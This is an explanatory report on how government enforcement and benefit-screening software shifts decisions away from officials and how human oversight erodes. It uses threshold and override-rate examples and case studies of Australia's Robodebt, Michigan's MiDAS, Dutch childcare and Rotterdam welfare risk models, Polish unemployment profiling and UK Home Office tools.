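# How public enforcement tools move from flagging cases to deciding them, and how human oversight weakens

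## What a flagging tool does and what the official decides

Public authorities look for possible breaches of the law, examine them, and act on the ones they can establish. Many now search with flagging tools, which are software that marks cases as possible breaches for an official to examine, such as an unfair term in a consumer contract or a benefit payment larger than the claimant was due. The official is the public employee who reviews the flag and has legal power to act on it. Authorities that use these tools usually say that an official makes every decision. Drift is the gradual shift of the real decision from the official to the tool, whether or not the written rules change. It can begin while the claim that officials make every decision still sounds true.

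### One clause, four steps

Suppose a gym's standard contract lets the club change any of its rules by posting a notice at reception, and a member who does not object within three days counts as having agreed. An authority's software scans the contract and marks this clause as probably unfair. An official reads the clause and agrees, and the authority writes to the gym.

The software only flags suspected unfair terms, and an official then assesses them under the law. An unfair term (an "abusive clause" in Polish sources) is a standard contract term that unlawfully disadvantages consumers. *UOKiK harnesses AI to counter proscribed contract clauses*, by the law firm GESSEL, explains that a term is unfair under Polish law if the parties did not negotiate it individually, it conflicts with good business practice, and it puts the consumer at a blatant disadvantage. Such a term does not bind the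 consumer, even if no authority ever reviews it, though there are exceptions for terms on the price or the main service. An official who applies this test has to look beyond the flagged clause. For example, another paragraph, which the tool scored separately, might give members a free exit whenever the rules change.

"Decision" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday speech. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, defines an administrative decision as a legally binding determination of what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm. The letter to the gym may not meet that definition. UOKiK, the Polish competition and consumer authority, sends what it calls "soft calls", which ask a firm to explain, change or stop what it is doing. It needs a formal decision to bind the firm. The sanction is a further step and can come years later. UOKiK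 imposed fines of PLN 1.15 billion in 2025, of which PLN 7.1 million concerned abusive clauses. Firms paid PLN 307.6 million under decisions that had become final, some from earlier years.

The usual assurance is only that officials make the final decision. OPI PIB, which developed the Polish contract-screening tool ARBUZ, says that the software scans contracts and the authority's staff make the final decision on whether to intervene. That can be true even when the software has taken over the legal assessment that comes before the decision. A good deal of enforcement also happens without a binding finding, since a gym that receives an official letter may well rewrite its contract. UOKiK estimates that its work in 2025 benefited consumers by at least PLN 160 million, including the benefit from soft calls and preliminary investigations.

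### More cases than staff

UOKiK had 640 employees at the end of 2025, 16 fewer than a year earlier. They also police cartels, mergers, state aid and product safety. The office issued 900 decisions in 2025, 530 of them on consumer protection. Meanwhile, every bank, phone company and gym in the country has standard contracts and can revise them at any time.

Authorities can screen only a tiny part of such a market by hand. In 2024 a network of national consumer authorities jointly checked websites for "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices against their interest. The OECD (2024) reports that the check covered 642 businesses across 26 countries, or about 25 per country, and that three quarters of the businesses used at least one dark pattern to market subscriptions. UOKiK's president, Tomasz Chróstny, argued in March 2026 that the digital market is developing faster than traditional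 supervisory tools.

In the United States, too, agency heads from both parties routinely tell Congress that they lack resources, and their staff feel pressure to settle cases instead of litigating, according to *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026), a Georgetown report. UNCTAD's *Checklist for consumer protection agencies deploying Artificial Intelligence*, which the Polish and Salvadoran consumer authorities drafted for a working group of the UN's trade and development body, also describes AI as a way to cope with limited resources and increasingly complex cases. Agencies have other reasons to automate besides staff shortages. Two officials may read the gym's clause differently, and Roehl lists impartiality and equal treatment among the reasons for automating, along with speed and efficiency.

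The shortage does not disappear when the tool arrives, though. It turns into a queue of flags.

### Scores, thresholds and precision

The simplest tools apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote, such as "flag any sentence that contains both *change* and *without notice*". Anyone can read the rule and see why it flagged a sentence. A machine learning system improves from data instead of following pre-programmed instructions for a task, as Riefa and Rivas explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Protection*. For contract terms, the data might be old clauses that officials or courts have already judged. The software turns each clause into a list of numbers, and a model (in effect a formula with many adjustable weights) turns that list into a score, say between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the clauses that people judged unfair tend to score high and the others low.

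If the gym's clause scores 0.91, the score reflects how much the clause resembles others that somebody once judged unfair. It is not a legal finding, and it can be read as a 91% chance of unfairness only if someone has checked that about 91 in 100 clauses with that score turn out to be unfair.

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a case or acts on it. In an invented example, an authority scans 10,000 clauses, of which 200 are unfair. With the threshold at 0.5, the tool flags 500 clauses, of which 150 are unfair, and misses the other 50 unfair ones. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are breaches, is 150/500, or 30%. With the threshold at 0.9, the tool flags only 120 clauses, of which 108 are unfair. Precision rises to 90%, but the tool now misses 92 unfair clauses.

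Whoever sets the threshold is making enforcement policy, even though the setting looks technical. If an official needs twenty minutes per flag, reading every flagged clause takes about 167 hours at the lower threshold and 40 at the higher one. A manager who can spare one official for one week will choose the higher threshold, which leaves 42 more unfair clauses unread.

### Frozen and retrained models

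A frozen model does not change until someone approves a new version. A clause that scores 0.91 today will score 0.91 next year, so the authority can test the model once and know how it behaves. But the model becomes outdated as traders reword their terms and courts refine the law. For much the same reason, UNCTAD's checklist advises regular updates guided by user feedback, with a review every three months. It also calls human review essential.

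Those two pieces of advice can conflict. Retraining means updating a model with new examples, and in an enforcement office the easiest examples to get are the officials' own decisions to accept a flag (confirmations) or reject it (overrides). As long as officials judge each case, a retrained model reflects their interpretation of the law.

With the threshold at 0.5, as before, 350 of the 500 flags are false alarms. A careful official overrides all 350, so the override rate, the share of flags rejected, is 70%. A hurried official correctly overrides 50 and confirms the rest, so 300 lawful clauses enter the training data labelled as unfair, each with an official's recorded approval. The next version of the model will then tend to score similar clauses higher.

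### Five stages, from ranking to acting

How much an official's verdict is worth depends partly on what the tool hands over. A working scale of five stages covers most arrangements.

| Stage | The tool | The official | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ranks cases | investigates afresh | nothing happens |
| 2 | flags a case and gives a reason | confirms or overrides | nothing happens |
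| 3 | drafts the letter or decision | signs, edits or refuses | nothing goes out |
| 4 | acts unless the official objects | objects in time, or not | the letter goes out |
| 5 | acts | checks samples | the letter has already gone out |

At stage 1 the official finds the gym's contract near the top of a list and starts reading with no view about which clause is the problem. At stage 2 the tool highlights the clause and supplies an argument against it. At stage 3 the tool has also written the letter, and disagreeing with it takes more work than agreeing. The biggest change comes between stages 3 and 4. Up to stage 3, enforcement waits for the official to act, so inattention delays it. From stage 4, it goes ahead unless the official objects in time.

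Roehl instead describes a continuum from systems that present data, through systems that suggest a decision, to systems that decide with no official involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the human's role, from operator to observer. At the fourth level the human is an approver, and the paper lists how to prevent disengagement and meaningless approvals as an open question.

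Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to ladders of this kind because they imply that every gain in automation reduces human control. He argues that good design can provide high levels of both, so they should be measured on separate axes. This is a reasonable objection, since an authority at stage 5 whose inspectors reopen one case in five, with time to do it properly, may control its tool better than an authority at stage 2 whose officials spend twenty seconds on each flag. The five stages therefore record only who does what and what happens by default. How much control the official has at a given stage has to be established separately.

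An office can also be at more than one stage at once. Roehl and Crompvoets (2025), in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, studied four areas of Danish administration, including agricultural subsidies and sickness benefits. In three of the four, systems make 70 to 80% of the decisions without an official. When a case is complex or lacks essential data, the same systems suggest next steps to an official, who carries them out and returns the case to the system.

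### Drift on paper and drift in practice

Formal drift is a change in the rules or thresholds themselves. For example, an authority might start sending warning letters automatically in cases that score above 0.95, then lower the threshold to 0.90 a year later. Each change may be sensible, and each leaves a record that an auditor or a court can find.

Drift in practice leaves no such record. The rules stay as they were, but the official stops judging. The office manual describes stage 2, and the work resembles stage 4. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, draws the consequence: if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect an automated one. The paper borrows the name "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under this kind of influence. Where officials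 rely heavily on recommendations, it advises authorities to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. (Data protection law has its own test for when a decision counts as automated.)

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, trace the idea to research on cockpit crews, who used automated cues instead of searching for information themselves. But an official can also doubt a flag and confirm it anyway. The EDPS points out that people with full power to override a tool may fear the consequences if it later proves right, or may feel unqualified to challenge it. An official with a long queue may also confirm a flag simply to save time. Training officials to distrust the software would do little about these other reasons.

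Drift in practice is also hard to detect from an office's statistics. In the invented example, the hurried official at the 0.5 threshold overrides 50 of 500 flags and lets 300 errors through. A careful official at the 0.9 threshold, where 12 of the 120 flags are false alarms, overrides those 12 and lets no errors through. Both have an override rate of 10%, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing how many of the flags were wrong.

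Retraining makes the two kinds of drift harder to tell apart. After an update, the threshold may still be 0.9 while the new model scores different clauses above it. If someone has to approve each version, the update is at least a formal change. But if the model updates itself as verdicts come in, what the office pursues can shift without a new rule or a lapse by any particular official.

### Which cases anyone examines

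A flagging tool can gain power without deciding any cases, because officials investigate only the cases it flags. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) sorts the tools of US federal agencies by task. It separates those that identify or prioritise enforcement targets, such as the predictive tools of the tax and securities agencies, from those that support rulings on individual cases. Kazim and Tomlinson describe triage systems in which the software determines what type or quality of human judgement a case requires, and some cases may get hardly any.

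They also report a distinction between commission and omission errors, which applies well to flagging tools. A commission error occurs when a person wrongly follows a tool's advice, as when an official confirms a false alarm. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the tool did not detect it. Careful review at stages 1 to 3 can catch a false alarm but not an omission, because a missed case produces no flag for the official to override.

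At the 0.9 threshold, the tool misses 92 unfair clauses in contracts that the authority counts as screened, and the traders receive no letter. No official rules on those clauses unless a consumer complains or an official happens to read one of the contracts for another reason. Without those rulings, the verdicts used to retrain the model omit these misses, so they can't help correct it.

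## Benefit debts raised without an official's check, 2013–2019

For decades, Australia's benefits administration used software to compare the income people reported while on benefits with what employers told the tax office they had paid them. The software flagged mismatches for officials to investigate. From 2015, the government removed the official's check and began raising debts directly from the mismatches, so a flag became a decision. The scheme, which the press called Robodebt, ran until November 2019.

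### Matches as leads

Officials used to treat a mismatch as a reason to open a file. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, explains in its *Report* that they reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An official checked the file, contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation and, if there wasn't, required the employer to supply more specific pay records. A debt could be raised only after these checks. This is stage 1 on the five-stage scale, where the tool ranks cases and the official investigates afresh.

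Officials needed the pay records because entitlement under the Social Security Act 1991 depends on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, regardless of earlier earnings. The tax data gave only a total for a period that the employer named, often the whole financial year. Officials sometimes divided this total evenly among the fortnights, a method known as income averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in Robodebt, they used it as a last resort, after a full investigation had failed to establish the real amounts, and few recipients seem to have complained.

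In November 2014 a manager at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, wrote in an email that the 2013–14 match had flagged 260,000 people and that the department could review about 30,000 of them. She proposed keeping the traditional review for the highest-risk cases. For the others, software would calculate a debt from the tax data without asking the employer.

### The 2015 redesign

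The proposal that went to the cabinet in March 2015 covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officials would have needed about 43 years to review them at 20,000 files a year. The government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of that was to come from this proposal, which was supposed to produce gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 for every review, including those that found nothing. The Royal Commission doubted the premise because a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and the files that officials had already reviewed for those years had probably yielded most of the money.

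To reach the target, Human Services changed five things:

- It treated the tax figure as the primary source on a person's earnings, and could act on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.
- It moved the burden of proof to recipients. They had to supply details that contradicted the figure, or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty.
- It applied averaging automatically whenever a recipient did not supply other information that the department accepted.
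- It put the process online so as to reduce its own staff's involvement, and preferably end it. The predicted savings depended on this.
- It went back about five years, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

After the redesign, a debt followed unless the recipient objected, whereas previously an official had to act first. This resembles stage 4 of the scale, except that the person who had to object in time was the recipient, who had no legal power to make an employer hand over pay records.

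Lawyers and policy staff had warned against this. In November 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received internal advice that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that it was unclear how an official could validly determine a debt this way. Its in-house lawyers raised a similar concern in December. The cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that no new legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

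This was formal drift, which normally leaves a record that others can check, but the cabinet's paperwork was wrong on the key point. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the submission, and that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and made no finding of corruption against the other four people.

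### How averaging creates a debt

In this invented example, a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman works in a warehouse from July to December, earning A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. After the job ends, she claims the benefit for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no earnings and receives A$500 each time. She owes nothing because she was entitled to every payment.

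Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$13,000 in the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. Divided by 26, that is A$500 a fortnight. With earnings of A$500, her benefit would have been

500 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$300,

so the software finds an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. The debt comes to A$2,600, and the penalty adds A$260.

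If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging would have put A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked and nothing in the rest, and there would have been no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Exact dates also would not have helped someone whose shifts varied from one fortnight to the next. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, notes that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

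A recipient who answered the letter could still end up with a debt. The online form showed the employer's name and the total earnings for the period, and asked the recipient to confirm both. If the recipient confirmed a correct total, the system averaged it. The Royal Commission found that people confirmed their totals with no warning that doing so would lead to a debt.

Averaging can also produce a figure that is too low, but Human Services' analysis in late 2014 found that it increased debts by 13% overall. When a staff member applied it to matches from 2010–11, 94% of the cases came out as overpayments. That share includes every case in which the formula produced a debt, whether or not the person owed one, so it doesn't measure the formula's precision.

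### 20,000 notices a week

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could expect most people to end up with an averaged debt. Some former recipients had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts, and others did not understand what the letter wanted. Staff had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. The system went ahead whatever the reason for a person's silence.

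The online system launched in full in September 2016, without a proper evaluation of the pilots. The manager who had been resisting the launch was on leave. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. The last part of the trial had involved around 1,000 recipients, but the department now sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officials used to review in a year.

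By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online process had debts based on averaging. That was 99,404 people.

### How the scheme ended

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won on the ground that averaging alone could not prove a debt, although one tribunal member decided in June 2016 that averaging was reasonable where there was no information about actual earnings. The rulings against averaging were the closest thing the scheme had to overrides, but Human Services corrected only the cases it lost and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

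Outside scrutiny failed too. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who had not received all the relevant information, reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the legal requirements. Ministers then cited his report for two years.

Two Federal Court cases forced the government to act. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on that data alone, and it settled the second case soon afterwards. In 2020 it agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, this meant refunding A$746 million to about 381,000 people and writing off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million, a figure the Australian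 Greens' *Robodebt* repeats.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In the US state of Michigan, the Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to make findings of fraud. Government Technology reported that the system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases that went back as far as 2007. In other cases, the computer flagged suspected fraud and passed the file to an investigator, so Michigan, unlike Australia, allows a comparison between the two methods.

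The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports a higher reversal rate, 93%, for the review's first batch of 22,427 cases.

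The agency referred only some cases, and these may have differed from the others from the start, so the 41-percentage-point gap does not measure how many errors the investigators caught. A reversal also did not always mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

Still, 44% is a very high rate for findings that staff had handled. Part of the explanation is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers roughly the first half of the staff-handled cases. Reviewers had reversed 6,872 of these. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks claimed as unemployed. Robodebt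 also averaged income, but over a longer period. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the agency's method, and reviewers reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown.

### Officials who applied the same rule

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for staff at Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the phases of the Australian scheme (PAYG is the tax data on wages). Officials handled the cases in this 2015 phase, but they too relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a recipient did not reply. When the online platform later failed, the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and income averaging continued.

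So having an official involved did not by itself protect recipients. An official who has to apply the averaging rule can check the division by 26 and will find it correct. Before 2015, investigations protected recipients because officials had a duty to look for the real fortnightly figures, the power to demand them from employers and enough time to do so. Human Services stopped those investigations mainly to save money.

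Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS learned from officials' decisions, unlike the risk scores that other authorities have trained on past investigations. The two cases are therefore evidence of what happens when an authority removes or weakens a check, but not that retraining causes drift.

### Australian reform up to 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their automated decisions in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body to audit such systems. In November 2023 the government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, it agreed only to consider a legal framework.

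Work on a federal framework for automated decision-making (ADM) has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In May 2026 the Attorney-General's Department (2026) still described the framework as under consideration. Two months later the government listed developing it among its AI safety priorities, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require risk assessments, a public register of systems, and a way for a human to override high-risk automation, according to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

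Some narrower rules are further along. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains that from 10 December 2026 privacy policies must include key details about the use of automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want new legislation, says that a system that itself makes an administrative decision under an Act needs express authority in legislation. That requirement would have been an obstacle for Robodebt, whose backers told the cabinet that they needed no new law. It constrains an agency less if the agency describes its software as a flagging tool and says that its officials decide.

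## Risk scores learned from past investigations, 2013–2026

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch tax authorities' system for childcare benefits kept a check by an official. From 2013 a "risk classification model" scored applications for the benefit, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. But payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family, and the official who then opened the file did not know why the model had selected it. This weakens the usual defence of such systems, that someone looks at every flag and will catch the software's mistakes before they do harm.

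### The Dutch childcare benefits model

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim back part of the cost of a registered day-care centre, from a third for high earners to as much as 96% for low-income families. The state pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so some families end up owing money without having done anything wrong.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, relying mainly on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The model's developers compared past applications recorded as correct with others recorded as incorrect. They used several dozen risk factors. An application that met a factor's criteria received one or more points, depending on the factor's weight, and the points added up to a risk score. The more a new application resembled past ones recorded as incorrect, the higher it scored.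 The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster.

Amnesty calls the algorithm "self-learning", which it defines as changing how it works without anyone programming the change. The comparison of old applications does not show that the algorithm changed itself in this way, since a model that stays fixed after training can also get its weights from past cases.

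There is separate evidence that officials' suspicions reached the training data. The tax authorities kept a monitoring list of people they suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe explain in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* that once a person was on the list, one of several risk models flagged any signal about them and forwarded it to an official. Until 2019 the authorities also used data from the list to train and test these models. This is a feedback loop, in which a tool's outputs shape the data it later learns from. People on the list were checked more often, which made a finding of fraud (right or wrong) more likely, and the models learned from the list which people to rate as risky. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. The paper identifies the loop but does not measure how much it changed anyone's score.

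### What the reviewing officials could see

The system was at two stages of the five-stage scale at once. It stopped a family's payments without waiting for an official, which is stage 5, but an official decided whether to apply the fraud label. A careful review could restore the money later, but the parents owed the day-care bill in the meantime.

The review was also weaker than it sounds. The Dutch officials were not told why the software had flagged a file, so they could not check the reason, such as an unusually large number of childcare hours, and reject the flag if the hours were right. They had to go through the file knowing only that it was high-risk. Under the rules, even a small fault, such as a missing signature on the day-care contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution, was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefit already paid and end future payments.

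Under those rules, an official could lawfully find a fault and confirm the flag without learning whether there was a good reason for it, so these confirmations were little evidence of how well the model worked. Parents also struggled to challenge the model, because the authorities often did not answer when they asked what was wrong or which document was missing.

Officials could also mistake a flag for a finding when it passed from one office to another. Enbergs and colleagues describe a box labelled "1x1" that was ticked by default in some cases before anyone had assessed them. The tick meant that the case needed further assessment, but officials at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise. They took it as proof of fraud, thinking that staff at the first office had already decided the case, and the person lost the right to a personal payment plan.

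### Nationality and income

The data protection authority established that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". It also established the points system, the suspension of payments and the lack of reasons given to officials. In December 2021 it fined the tax authorities for processing personal data in a discriminatory and unlawful way when they checked applications.

Amnesty went further, concluding that people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores, that the model amounted to racial profiling, and that the use of citizenship as an input revealed an assumption that some nationalities were more prone to fraud. The Dutch government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty's answer is convincing, since a model that scores people partly on whether they are Dutch scores them partly on nationality. But the presence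 of this input does not show how much weight it had or how many non-Dutch families the model selected because of it.

Figures on who was checked support the broader charge. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of non-Dutch origin were selected considerably more often than parents of Dutch origin under several forms of supervision. That finding covers more than the model, since officials also selected some people by hand. In one such case, after an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. If a model later trains on the results of such investigations, the officials' choice of whom to investigate becomes part of the model.

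Income played a less direct role. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), describes a principle that the tax authorities called *hothor*, from the Dutch for "high benefit, high risk". They regarded people with the largest benefits as the most likely to commit fraud. Because the benefit covers a larger share of the costs for poorer families, the principle mostly affected people on low incomes. There is a case for checking large payments first, since errors in them cost more, but the size of a possible loss is not evidence that the person is dishonest.

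### How much of the harm came from the model

Even if the model had selected only applications with a real fault, a family that had received €12,000 and forgotten a signature could still have had to repay all of it. If an official had labelled the parents fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, they would by default also have received the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Nobody verified this second label, and parents who had it could not repay in instalments.

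Those consequences came from law and policy. The tax authorities also had an incentive to look for money, because policy required them to show that their fraud detection recovered enough to pay for itself. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to discrimination or to the model, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wrote that the extent of the model's role remained unclear. The model helped decide which families went through this system, and it stopped their payments when they entered. A fairer model would have changed which families suffered, and perhaps how many, but a family would still have faced the same consequences after an official found a missing signature.

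By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. The scandal had brought down the Dutch cabinet that January.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam used a learned score in a more restrained way. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules and investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year on average. This was stage 1 of the scale, because an investigation had to find a problem before anyone's benefit could be stopped.

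The city built the model with the consultancy Accenture and trained it on 12,707 past investigations, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label included unintentional breaches. The model had 500 decision trees, each a sequence of up to nine questions about a person, and each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Together, the trees turned 315 pieces of information into a score between 0 and 1.

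Some of that information was officials' own impressions, including comments on a person's physical appearance. Officials' judgements therefore entered the model twice, as facts about the person and as the verdict it had to predict. A remark that an official typed after an appointment could feed into a person's risk score and help send an investigator to their home years later.

Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code, along with the training data, which the city had accidentally left in a file of charts. To test the effect of gender, the journalists ran two copies of the data through the model, one with everyone listed as a man and the other with everyone listed as a woman. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any gap in the scores came from the gender field. They ran similar tests for the other inputs, and also used synthetic data in case the model behaved differently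 on people it had been trained on.

Women, young people, parents and people who shared a home scored higher, as did people with money problems or a history of addiction. So did people who spoke poor Dutch, which is a close stand-in for ethnic background. The training data was unrepresentative of the city's welfare recipients as a whole. The city also withheld data on how often each group broke the rules, citing privacy, so the journalists could not check how accurate the model was for each group.

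The model's accuracy was poor overall. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than picking people at random. If random checks found a breach in 10 of every 100 households, checks guided by the model would find one in about 15, and the other 85 households would be investigated for nothing. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who looked at the city's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

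An official who investigates properly can clear those 85 households, a protection that Robodebt's victims did not have. But officials clear people only after investigating them, and some investigations included home visits in which, according to people who had been through them, investigators searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Reviewers also do not see the households that the model ranked too low.

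Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021 while it worked on an update. It told the journalists that it did so because internal assessments had found bias that it could not remove. The code included a script for checking whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

### Poland's 0.6% override rate

Poland's profiling of unemployed people, which ran from 2014 to 2019, has a figure for how often officials disagreed with the software, unlike either Dutch case. The Polish tool was simpler than the Dutch ones because it used a fixed points formula instead of learning from past cases. It scored a person's record and interview answers, then placed them in one of three profiles. Officials could change the profile, which determined what help the job centre could offer.

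Officials changed only about 0.6% of profiles, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons they gave for leaving a profile alone included lack of time, fear of trouble with their supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective, and only the last of these resembles automation bias.

The low override rate is weak evidence of poor oversight unless the tool's error rate is also known. If the tool misplaced 6 people in 1,000, officials may have corrected every error, but if it misplaced 100, at least 94 of them received the wrong kind of help. Officials can also influence a profile earlier, through how they ask a question or record an answer, and the override rate does not count those cases.

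To tell these apart, someone has to assess a sample of the same people without seeing the profile and compare the results. The officials cited fear of supervisors and lack of time, which are reasons to leave a profile alone whether or not it is right. It would therefore be surprising if the 0.6% included most of the errors, though we can't tell from these explanations how many errors there were.

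Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling scheme in 2018 because the data it used were set out in a ministerial regulation instead of an act of parliament. The ruling did not settle whether an official who changes 6 profiles in 1,000 is really deciding. The government ended the profiling in 2019.

### Two tools at the British Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool" that rated each applicant green, amber or red, partly based on nationality. An official then decided the application, but a red rating brought closer scrutiny. In 2017 the independent inspector of borders warned that the tool could end up deciding applications in practice.

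The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the department to court with the legal campaign group Foxglove. They argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and reinforced itself, because refusals counted against later applicants from the same country. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, and promised a redesign. It did not accept the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

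A later tool, IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), recommends which immigration cases officials should act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests, and the Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation, but they could accept one without explanation by clicking a button and confirming that other systems were up to date.

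Rejecting a recommendation took more work than accepting it, because the department asked for a written explanation only for rejections. Such explanations are useful because they can reveal faults in the tool that a bare "no" would hide. But an official with forty cases left to review could save time by accepting a recommendation, whatever the merits of the case.

The department replied that IPIC follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning, that it makes the work more efficient, and that an official remains responsible for every decision. If IPIC does not learn, hurried acceptances cannot be used to retrain it as if they were considered judgements. But this does not address the complaint about the extra work, which would apply equally to a list drawn up by hand. The documents show how the department designed the task, but not how often the design led officials to accept a bad recommendation.

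### The Dutch position in 2026

On 7 May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme called on the Dutch government to stop its current uses of data-driven profiling and limit the spread of new ones. The commission, which the government had set up in 2022 partly because of the childcare scandal, recommended random checks or checks on everyone instead. If the government continues profiling, the commission wants it to prove beforehand that the profiling has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects.

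The commission argues that learning from past enforcement is circular, because inspectors who concentrate on a group record more breaches in it, and those records are then used to justify further concentration. It also argues that authorities often have no good evidence that profiling works better than random checks, and that people rarely know they have been profiled, so they can't contest it.

Later Dutch cases support the commission's view that authorities have not learned to police themselves. When DUO, the agency that pays student grants, looked for students falsely claiming to live away from their parents, it was more likely to check those with a migration background. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported on OxRec, a tool for estimating the risk of reoffending that the probation service applied about 44,000 times a year. The inspectorate found software errors and badly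 outdated data, and the probation service had taken no concrete measures after warnings in 2020 of possible discrimination. The service stopped using the tool after the inspection. A national register might help outsiders spot such tools, but authorities classify their own entries, and in late March they had marked only 38 of 1,392 algorithms as high-risk AI systems.

Others would regulate profiling instead of stopping it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, in a framework revised in 2025, treats risk profiling as lawful if the authority makes every possible effort to prevent discrimination. A draft national standard released for consultation in March 2026 would require a trial in practice and an independent audit before an authority uses a profiling algorithm. Its drafters disagreed on whether an authority may ever justify a profile that indirectly disadvantages people by race. The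 majority thought it might in theory, while Amnesty and two other groups said that government risk profiling never meets the test for justification in practice.

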